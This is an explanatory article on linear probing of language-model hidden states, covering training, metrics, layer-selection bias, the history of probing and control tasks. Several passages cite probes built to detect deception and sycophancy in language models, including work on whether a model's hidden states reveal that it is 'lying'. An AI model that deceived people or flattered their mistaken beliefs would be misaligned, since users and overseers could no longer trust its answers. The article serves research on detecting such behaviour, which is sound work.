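# Linear Probing of Hidden States in Language Models, and Confounds from Differences in Generated Text

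## What is a linear probe, and how is one trained?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to test whether that activity can be used to predict some property. In a language model, the property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a sentence, or whether the model is playing a deceptive role. Training changes only the classifier, not the network. The method takes little compute and is widely used, but its results are easy to overinterpret. A probe that separates true sentences from false ones may depend on truth, or on something that correlates with truth in the dataset. This problem is worse when the model writes its own text, because different conditions then produce different words, and the words alone may be enough to predict the condition.

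### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model has a vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary. The embeddings of the text's tokens then pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and its vectors have 4,096 entries each.

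Most current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer adds to the vectors instead of replacing them. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. If hₖ stands for the vectors after layer k, the update has this form, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give with some rescaling steps left out:

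hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attention(hₖ₋₁) + MLP(h′ₖ)

Here h′ₖ is the total after the attention part adds its output. The running total is called the residual stream. After ten layers, it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of ten attention parts and ten MLPs. A hidden state is the residual stream at one layer and one token position, so a 50-token text run through Llama-3.1-8B yields 1,600 hidden states, not counting the embeddings.

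In models that generate text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so its hidden state can reflect only those tokens. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, relied on this when they probed the word "cat" in the sentence 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' Anything they found at "cat" could come only from that word and the two before it.

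### From labelled texts to a fitted probe

Training a linear probe starts with labelled texts. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used short statements, such as claims that a given city is in a given country, each labelled true or false. They trained on a random 80% of a dataset and tested on the other 20%. A random split can put examples about the same word or topic in both sets, which could raise the test score. To prevent this, Acharya and colleagues put all examples about the same word on the same side of the split, and Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, did the same with pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet".

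The researcher then runs every text through the frozen model and saves the hidden states, which become the probe's only input. There are far too many to use them all, so the researcher next chooses a layer and a token position.

No single layer is best for probing every property. On Llama-3.1-8B, Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, settled on layer 12 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (deferring to a user's mistaken belief) and layer 20 for high-stakes conversations. They suggest that more complex properties become readable in later layers. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found a different pattern for social bias in two older models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. In its mixed-data setting, the last layer was never the best, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight cases, probably because the evidence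 for bias lay in particular words.

Many researchers take the hidden state at the last token, since attention can gather information there from the whole text. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop that ends each statement. At the final word, hidden states sometimes grouped by word, so statements ending in "China" lay together whether they were true or false. The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the hidden states of all the tokens of interest. Because the probe's score is a weighted sum, scoring this average gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores. A third option, attention pooling, trains extra weights that determine how much each token counts.

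Which of these works best depends on where the evidence appears in the text. Bajwa and Poesio found that probes for high stakes, which depend on a whole situation, did better on new data when they used every token. For sycophancy, the last token worked best because the replies followed a template and differed mostly in their final word, so averaging diluted the difference. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, likewise found that mean pooling did better on one family of datasets and the last token did better on another. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of errors in financial question answering, averaging over the answer's tokens worked better than using the last token of the prompt, but that comparison also changes which text the probe has access to.

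Now the probe itself. The usual choice is logistic regression, which turns a hidden state h into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The product w·h multiplies each entry of the hidden state by its own weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the w and b that minimise a loss over the N training examples, which *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) sets out in this form:

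−(1/N) Σ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + α‖w‖²

The label yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. Confident mistakes add much more to the sum than confident correct predictions do. A positive example adds about 4.6 if p = 0.01, but only 0.01 if p = 0.99. The last term penalizes large weights, which matters because there are many ways to fit a training set by accident when it has only a few hundred examples with thousands of entries each. Researchers choose α using data separate from the test set. Before training, they usually rescale every entry to mean 0 and variance 1, using means and variances computed only from the training examples.

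The difference-of-means direction needs no optimisation at all. With μ⁺ the average hidden state of the positive examples and μ⁻ that of the negative ones,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻, and the score of a hidden state is θ·h.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose that hidden states had two entries instead of thousands. Two positive texts give (3,1) and (2,2), and two negative texts give (1,1) and (0,2). The positive average is (2.5, 1.5), the negative average is (0.5, 1.5), and the difference is (2,0). The scores follow by multiplication:

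| Hidden state | Class | Score with (2,0) |
|---|---|---|
| (3,1) | positive | 2×3 + 0×1 = 6 |
| (2,2) | positive | 2×2 + 0×2 = 4 |
| (1,1) | negative | 2×1 + 0×1 = 2 |
| (0,2) | negative | 2×0 + 0×2 = 0 |

The positive scores average 5 and the negative scores average 1, so the midpoint threshold is 3, which classifies all four states correctly.

Logistic regression would give a different result here. Within each class, the second entry goes up by 1 when the first goes down by 1, so the two entries sum to 4 for both positive states and 2 for both negative ones. With a very light penalty, logistic regression gives the two entries nearly equal weights, because their sum separates the classes by the widest margin. The second entry has the same values in both classes, so it can't predict the class on its own and helps only by canceling variation in the first.

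Marks and Tegmark regard this as a defect when the aim is to find the direction along which a model represents truth, because an overlapping feature can tilt the logistic weights away from that direction. The tilt helps when classifying more examples of the same kind, and they add a similar correction to their own difference-of-means probe in that case. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means depends only on the two class centres, while logistic regression fits all the training examples. In practice, the two methods often perform similarly. On medical questions in several writing styles, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports similar scores for both methods in every style but one, where the difference of means did better in all four models.

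### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly. It depends on the threshold and on the mix of classes. If 90% of the test statements are true, a rule that always answers "true" scores 90%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ordering is 1. In the worked example, the positive state scores higher in all four positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If texts from another source raise the first entry of every state by 2, the scores become 10, 8, 6 and 4. All are above the threshold of 3, so accuracy drops to 50%, but the AUROC stays at 1. Bajwa and Poesio preferred AUROC because no single threshold suited both kinds of probe or both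 familiar and new data. Using a probe as an alarm still requires choosing a threshold, even when the AUROC is high.

The choice of test texts can matter more than the choice of metric. Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes scored between 0.948 and 1.000 on unseen facts in the same format as the training data. On role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie, the highest score was 0.706.

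### Why the probe stays linear

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so a good score is more likely to reflect information in the hidden states than the probe's own computation, although even a linear probe can memorise to some extent. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports another argument for simple probes from earlier work, which is that a complex probe may infer features the network itself never uses. A linear probe also provides a direction that researchers can add to hidden states to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

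How much performance a probe loses by being linear varies. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), a nonlinear probe came within 0.01 AUROC of the linear one in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. By contrast, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.824, compared with 0.933 for an attention probe. An attention probe also weights the tokens differently, so that gap doesn't necessarily mean that the property was stored nonlinearly. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the failure of one linear probe as proof that the information is missing.

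### Picking the best layer

Training one probe per layer on a 32-layer model produces 32 test scores. Each score depends partly on chance, because a finite test set happens to suit some probes better than others, and the highest score is likely to have benefited from that chance. If a researcher uses the test scores to choose a layer and then reports that layer's score, it tends to overstate how well the probe works.

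Vicidomini measured the effect by randomly swapping "true" and "false" within 45 sentence pairs and repeating the whole analysis, including the search over 29 layers. The best layer's AUROC still averaged 0.588 across runs, and it exceeded 0.664 in about one run in twenty. The real labels gave 0.938, so the layer search doesn't explain his result, but a score of 0.65 from the same search would have been weak evidence of a real signal.

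Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, studied models of brain recordings, which have the same statistical problem. They compared the highest test score of any layer with the test score of the layer that did best on separate validation data. The highest score was greater by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, the intermediate layer chosen by test score beat the model's output layer, but the one chosen on validation data scored below it. Acharya and colleagues found much less inflation, between 0.001 and 0.019 in accuracy, with 12 layers and 800 examples per task. The bias from choosing a layer by its test score can thus be trivial or large enough to create a finding, and readers can't tell which from the best layer's score alone.

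The remedies have only small drawbacks. Bajwa and Poesio chose their layer by cross-validation within the training set, fitting the probe on four fifths of the set, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and rotating which fifth was held out. *Confidently Wrong* fixed the layer in advance at two-thirds of the model's depth, which turned out to be the best layer for two models and was 0.013 AUROC below the best in the third. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports results for every layer.

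### What a good score establishes

A property is decodable when a stated kind of probe can predict it from hidden states better than a stated baseline. The kind of probe and the baseline both matter. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8, which can't be called high or low without something to compare it with. Acharya and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline can affect the conclusion. When their prompt did not ask for a word's last letter, the hidden state at the end of the prompt still seemed to retain some information about that letter, judged against a baseline that guessed the most common answer. That advantage almost disappeared when the baseline used simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains.

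Success on held-out examples shows that the property is decodable in this sense, but the model may not use the information. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also depend on a correlate of the property. Ruling out these possibilities takes further evidence, such as interventions on the hidden states or tests in which the property and its correlates are no longer correlated. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* reports that its probes could predict the carries in arithmetic problems, but leaves open whether the direction they found has any causal role in the calculation.

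## Where did probing come from, and what has it been used to show?

Linear probes predate the chat models that researchers now study with them. In the mid-2010s, many language systems used word embeddings that gave each word the same vector in every sentence. These embeddings improved parsers and translation systems, but the improvement revealed little about what information the vectors contained. Researchers could find out more directly by training a small classifier on the vectors.

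### Classifiers on word and sentence vectors

Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, trained linear classifiers on six kinds of word embedding in seven languages to predict properties such as part of speech, tense, case and gender. Each word has the same vector in every sentence, so a classifier can't use it to distinguish present-tense "put" from past-tense "put". Köhn therefore estimated the highest possible accuracy by giving every word its most common label. The better embeddings came near this ceiling on all the tasks, and part of speech was the easiest property to recover. With one popular kind of embedding, the classifier got 94.4% of parts of speech right. An earlier study had sorted vectors of that kind into 1,000 clusters and matched each cluster to a part of speech, which gave at most 85.8%.

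Köhn kept the classifier linear for a geometric reason. A linear classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest. If "noun" scores highest at two points, it also scores highest everywhere on the line between them, because each score changes at a constant rate along that line. The vectors that the classifier labels as nouns therefore lie in a single convex region. High accuracy is evidence that the vectors contain information about word class, and also that vectors of the same class mostly lie in one such region.

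Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the method to machine translation in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (2016). They studied encoders, which turn the source sentence into vectors that another part of the system uses to produce the translation. They used logistic regression on these vectors to predict properties such as the tense of the main verb and the sequence of phrases at the top level of the sentence. Their work was part of the early evidence that networks learn some syntax without being explicitly taught grammar.

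In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested for three more basic properties: a sentence's length, the words in it, and their order. Their classifier had a hidden layer, so it was not a linear probe. They compared two ways of turning a sentence into one vector. The simpler one averaged the word embeddings. The other used an LSTM (a network that reads one word at a time and updates its state after each) trained to reproduce its input sentence.

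In the word-order task, the classifier received the sentence vector and the embeddings of two words, and had to predict which word came first. It reached 91% accuracy with the largest LSTM and 70% with the averaged vectors. Averaging discards word order, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average, so the classifier had to be using information from outside the sentence vector. Adi and colleagues then removed the sentence vector and trained on the two word embeddings alone. Accuracy fell by only about 3 points, because the classifier had mostly learned which English words tend to come before which others. When they shuffled the words of every sentence, accuracy dropped to chance with the averaged vectors but stayed almost as high as before with the LSTM.

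This was an early example of a confound in probing and of a control that exposed it. The probe scored 70% on held-out sentences, but most of that accuracy came from regularities in the text. In the length task, by contrast, the information was in the vector, as a by-product of averaging. Probes on averaged vectors predicted sentence length with 45% to 65% accuracy, against about 20% for guessing the most common length, and replacing every word with a random one barely lowered the score. Adi and colleagues found that the vectors get shorter as sentences get longer, because averaging more values scattered around zero gives a result closer to zero.

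### A probe at every layer

The name "probe" comes largely from work on images. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of image-recognition networks, and compared the classifiers to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last, and it fell at almost every step between them.

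A linear probe can classify images more accurately from a later layer, even though no layer can add information about the image that was not in the layer before. Alain and Bengio explained this with a photograph of a lion. A printout of the image file's raw bytes contains at least as much information as the photograph, but only the photograph would help someone who needed to recognize the lion and run. Later layers similarly put information into a form that a simple classifier can use, so a linear probe measures how accessible a property is.

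They also found that features from an untrained network can improve a probe's accuracy. On handwritten digits, a linear classifier's error dropped from 8% to 2% when it used features from a network with random weights. In another test, they built a 128-layer network with a shortcut around its first half. The network learned its task, but probes showed that the first half carried no useful signal, a fault that couldn't be seen in the training loss. They concluded more broadly that classes become easier to separate linearly with depth, even though the training loss applies directly only to the final layer.

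### Diagnostic classifiers

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, used linear probes to choose between two accounts of how a network evaluates arithmetic expressions. The network had only 15 hidden units, read each expression one symbol at a time, and learned to predict the answer.

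Hupkes and colleagues trained linear models to predict, from hidden states, the intermediate values that two strategies would produce while solving arithmetic expressions. A recursive strategy solves each bracket separately and stores the partial results, while a cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression. After the 3 in (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), the recursive value is −1, the value of the innermost bracket, and the cumulative value is 6, since 5 − (2 − 3) = 6. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative values and 0.52 with the recursive ones.

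Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network follows something like the cumulative strategy, but the match was imperfect. The probe did badly when the brackets nested to the right, which the cumulative strategy does not explain, and its predictions changed gradually where the true totals jump. The researchers also treated high probe accuracy as a sign that the network computes the value in question. Decodability alone does not support that inference, although comparing two specific hypotheses gives more evidence than a single high score would.

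### Ten tasks for sentence encoders

By 2018 there were many sentence encoders but no standard way to compare what they encoded. *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten probing tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences. Some concerned surface features such as sentence length, and others concerned grammar, such as the depth of the parse tree. The rest required some grasp of meaning. In one, for example, the task was to detect whether a word had been replaced with an implausible one.

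Longer sentences tend to have deeper trees, so they sampled sentences to remove the correlation between length and depth. For tense, they made sure that no main-verb form in the test set had been a target in training, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising that "went" is past. They could not tell whether Shi and colleagues had taken the same precaution.

Their main results come from a classifier with a hidden layer. The table gives its accuracy, in percent, on five of the tasks. Both LSTM columns use the same architecture, which reads the sentence in both directions.

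| Task | Guessing the most common class | Averaged word embeddings | LSTM with random weights | LSTM trained to translate English to French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Singular or plural subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Depth of parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| One word replaced | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

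The trained encoder scored 89.5% for tense, where chance is 50%, but this was only 0.3 points better than the same encoder with random weights. Averaged word embeddings did nearly as well because English sentences are redundant, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. The result for replaced words is harder to explain. Averaged embeddings were barely above chance, yet the untrained LSTM matched the trained one, and Conneau and colleagues found no clear pattern in its mistakes.

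They concluded that encoders capture a wide range of linguistic properties beyond what strong baselines capture, and that a good part of this comes from the architecture before any training. The table supports both claims, but how strongly varies greatly by task. The table also raised the question of how much of a score comes from the probe itself, which researchers later studied using control tasks with arbitrary labels.

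### Layer by layer through BERT

Researchers soon began probing BERT, a transformer from Google that learned by filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence followed another. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed the 24-layer version on eight tasks. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT.

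To locate a property, they trained a series of probes. The first used only the word embeddings, and each later probe added one more layer. The rise in score at each step showed how much the new layer helped. They also trained a probe on a weighted mix of all layers and looked at which layers received the most weight.

On both measures, part of speech came first, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran these analyses as separate steps in much the same order, so Tenney and colleagues described BERT as rediscovering the classical pipeline.

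The order holds on average, but individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at early layers favoured labelling "toronto" as a place. Once the semantic-role probe identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the preferred label changed to an organisation, the sports team. The two measures also pointed to different layers, with scores rising fastest over layers 1 to 7 but the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues put this down to shallow cues that let a probe guess many easy cases early.

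### The structural probe

Most of these probes predicted a label. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) tested whether hidden states contain an entire parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on.

A blog post about the method, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food." In its parse tree, "chef" links directly to "was", because the chef is out of food. "Store" comes right before "was" in the sentence but is four links away in the tree, going from "store" to "to", "ran", "chef" and then "was". The number of links between two words is their tree distance. The distances between all pairs of words are enough to rebuild the tree, apart from the direction of the links, because any two words at distance 1 are directly linked.

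Hidden states also carry a lot besides syntax, so the plain distance between two of them need not resemble tree distance. The structural probe therefore multiplies each hidden state by a matrix B before measuring:

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

In words, subtract one hidden state from the other, multiply the result by B, square each entry, and add up the squares. Training looks for one matrix B, the same for every sentence, that minimises

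Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

Here d_T is the tree distance between two words and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs of words, from dominating the sum.

Hewitt and Manning matched the tree to squared distance because it worked better in practice, and a small example suggests why. Suppose B sent the five words on the path to these points:

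| Word | Position after multiplying by B |
|---|---|
| was | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| chef | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| ran | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| to | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| store | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

Every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others. The squared distance from "was" to "store" is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, and from "chef" to "store" it is 3, as in the tree. With enough dimensions, squared distances can match any tree in this way. Ordinary distances can't match even a word with three neighbours. Each neighbour would have to be 1 away from the word and 2 away from the other neighbours, so every pair would have to sit on directly opposite sides of the word, which only two points can do.

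To test the probe on new sentences, Hewitt and Manning joined the words into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted how many links agreed with the reference parse. The best layer of BERT-large recovered 82.5% of the links, and ELMo, an older recurrent model, reached 77.0%. Linking each word to the next one recovered 48.9%. The strongest baseline, which passed ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained recurrent layer, reached 59.8%. The syntactic information also fit in relatively few dimensions. Letting B produce more than 64 or 128 brought no further gain, although BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024.

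A companion probe used the squared length of Bh to predict each word's depth in the tree, and these depths supply the missing direction of the links. At one BERT layer, the probe correctly identified the root of the sentence 90.1% of the time.

Hewitt and Manning took this as evidence that entire syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of both models, although neither was trained on parse trees. They accepted that a deep network would almost certainly parse better from the same hidden states, but they wanted to test a narrow claim about geometry. The gap of more than 20 points over the untrained layer supports that claim.

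Later work questioned whether the probe had isolated syntax. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* took two syntactic probes trained on normal text and tested them on sentences that were grammatical but meaningless. Both probes did worse on these sentences than on normal ones for BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and one lost 15.4 points on average. Part of their success on ordinary sentences had come from cues in word meaning.

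### From grammar to truth

By 2022, when *Computational Linguistics* published Belinkov's survey of probing classifiers, researchers generally agreed on the main cautions about probing. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) makes only a brief point in a footnote, citing the survey among other work, that a probe's success or failure at detecting a property doesn't establish whether the model uses it.

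Researchers also began to probe for different properties. Language models could now answer questions but often answered wrongly, so it was natural to ask whether their hidden states could reveal that an answer was false. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023) used the short factual statements described earlier to look for a single direction along which models represent truth.

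The word "lying" implies that the model has the right answer and gives another. Liu and colleagues tested how often the evidence fits that description. They put questions to two models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and compared the models' answers with those of a logistic-regression probe on the final layer. Asked whether the musician Sting is a police officer, for example, a model could give "yes" a probability of 0.70 while the probe favoured "no". The datasets were BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), SciQ (science exam questions) and CREAK (true and false claims). Accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

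| Dataset | GPT2-XL, asked directly | GPT2-XL, probe | GPT-J, asked directly | GPT-J, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

The probe won every comparison, but that alone is little evidence that the model was lying. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements between the probe and the model by how confident each was. They used "deception" for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, without claiming intent. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Most other disagreements arose when the probe or the model was unsure. In "confabulation", the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was uncertain. In "heterogeneity", each did better on different questions, so a weighted average of their probabilities could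 do better than either. On SciQ, this average raised GPT-J's score to 90.5%.

The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from many labelled examples while the model had to answer without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its direct answers were more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but less accurate by 1.7 on BoolQ. The probe's large lead on CREAK before this training may also be partly due to the prompt, since they thought a better one probably existed. Their results show that a probe can be more accurate than a model's answers for ordinary reasons, such as the probe's labelled training data, though they don't rule out that a model could represent one answer and give another.

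### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Much recent probing has a practical aim. *LPASS* (2025) applied linear probes to compressed language models that look for security vulnerabilities in code. It describes a set-up close to Alain and Bengio's, in which a classifier after each layer predicts something simple, such as the number of lines in a program. It also lists work that used probes to study hallucinations or reduce sycophancy.

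The 2026 work mentioned earlier has similarly practical aims. It covers probes for deception and sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and production probes for Google's Gemini models.

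## Does high accuracy reflect the model or the probe?

A probe is trained on labels that the language model never received, so it may score well partly because of what it learned from them, even if the hidden states do little more than distinguish one word from another. Conneau and colleagues found a hint of this when their encoder with random weights came within a point of the trained one at predicting tense.

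Even a linear probe can memorise its training data. With hidden states of 4,096 entries, a linear classifier with a constant term can fit any assignment of two labels to as many as 4,097 examples, unless the examples are arranged in a special way, such as three on one line. Many probing datasets have only a few hundred examples. Testing on held-out examples reveals the simplest kind of memorisation. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes had the right answer among their top ten guesses at least 95% of the time on training data. On test data, 426 of them had it there less than half the time.

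A held-out test is less informative when the same words appear in the training and test sets, because a probe that has memorised "table" as a noun will label it correctly in new sentences where it is a noun.

### Probing an untrained network

One way to estimate the probe's own contribution is to train it on an untrained network. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared LSTMs trained on translation, language modelling and two other tasks with LSTMs that had random weights. The probes had one hidden layer and labelled each word in newspaper text with either one of 45 part-of-speech tags or one of 1,327 "supertags", finer categories that specify how a word combines with the words around it.

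The table gives accuracy in percent for different amounts of probe training data. The simple baseline assigns each word its most common tag in that data. The trained model is a pair of language models, one reading forwards and one backwards. Both network columns show results for the best layer above the word embeddings.

| Task and share of probe training data | Most common tag for each word | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
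|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With probes trained on all the labels, the untrained network scored only about 3 points below the trained model on part of speech and 8 points below it on supertags. With 1% of the labels, the untrained network did worse than the simple baseline, while the trained model lost little accuracy on part of speech.

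Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of words. An untrained LSTM, whose weights are random, still mixes the current word and its neighbours into each hidden state, so a probe with enough labelled examples can learn which combinations go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a hidden state, choosing from about 1,000 words. Probes did better on the untrained LSTMs than on any trained one. The trained networks' advantage at tagging therefore can't come from preserving more information about which words are nearby.

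*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making this comparison routine. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found that activity in a dead salmon predicted the emotions in photographs, an artefact that disappears after correcting for multiple comparisons. The paper's example is a BERT with random weights, given 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple probe on its averaged hidden states predicted whether a review was positive with better than chance accuracy. In harder cases, correcting for multiple comparisons is not enough, because the effect is well above chance but no larger than the same analysis finds in a random network. The paper therefore proposes using random networks as the null hypothesis.

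If a probe scores clearly higher on a trained network than on an untrained one, the architecture and the probe's labels can't explain the whole score. But training could have made a correlate of the target property easier to read, rather than the property itself, and this comparison can't distinguish the two. Equal scores are also hard to interpret, because a probe can reach the same accuracy in different ways on the two networks.

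### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network but changed the labels. For their part-of-speech control task, they randomly assigned one of the 45 tags to each distinct word in the data, roughly matching the real tag frequencies, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might always be labeled an adverb, and "quickly" a plural noun. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels from the same hidden states and tested it on held-out sentences.

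Nothing about English predicts the random tags. The probe can succeed only by working out which word it has been given and recalling that word's tag. Its accuracy has a ceiling, set by the share of test words that also appear in the training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Selectivity is the gap between the two tasks:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

These are the results, in percent, for the first layer of ELMo above its word embeddings:

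| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are almost tied on the real task, but the large multilayer ones also learned more than 92% of the arbitrary tags, so their accuracy on real tags is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe is much more selective, though it still got 71.2% of the arbitrary tags right, so being linear doesn't prevent memorisation. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity by 12 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of both multilayer probes on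 this task.

Selectivity can also conflict with accuracy. In a second task, the probe had to predict which word each word depends on in the parse tree. In the control version, an arbitrary rule fixed whether every occurrence of a given word attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on the real task with a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, but its selectivity was −0.7, meaning that it was slightly more accurate on the control task than on the real one. Hewitt and Liang took the higher accuracy as a sign that the simpler probe cannot extract some syntactic information, so choosing a probe by selectivity alone would miss that information.

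The control task also helps compare trained and untrained networks when probes score about the same on both. On part of speech, a linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's word embeddings. Control accuracy was about 65% on the trained layer and 76% on the untrained network, so word identity was harder to read from the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang concluded that the part-of-speech probe on the trained layer must depend more on what ELMo had learned. This evidence is indirect, because the control probe and the part-of-speech probe are trained separately and may use different features, but it agrees with Zhang and Bowman's test on neighbouring words.

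### What a control task can test

A control task tests for memorisation only if its random labels follow something the probe could memorise. Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a different control. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffled labels in a three-way classification task, and average accuracy over 13 models fell to 0.332, about chance. Even a probe that could memorise a great deal would fall to chance, because shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples. According to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), shuffling tests whether performance depends on the match between labels and hidden states, and not on label balance or the fitting procedure alone. It can expose a leak in the pipeline, but it provides little evidence about whether the probe has memorised words.

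Word-based labels aren't always suitable either. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) includes tasks on short word sequences in which no sequence appears in both the training and test sets, so memorising whole sequences doesn't help a probe on the test set. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) raises the related objection that character-counting labels don't allow the word-by-word memorisation that control tasks were designed to detect.

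In other cases, researchers can base the random labels on something else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and patched them into another run, which sometimes let the model recover the answer. Probes predicted which states would work. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.

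The study therefore used two controls based on position. An "origin" control gave all states at one position the same random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by recovering the position. A "within-position" control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat the within-position control in all 50 cases in the main analysis, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position can't explain that gap, but another feature that varies among states at the same position could.

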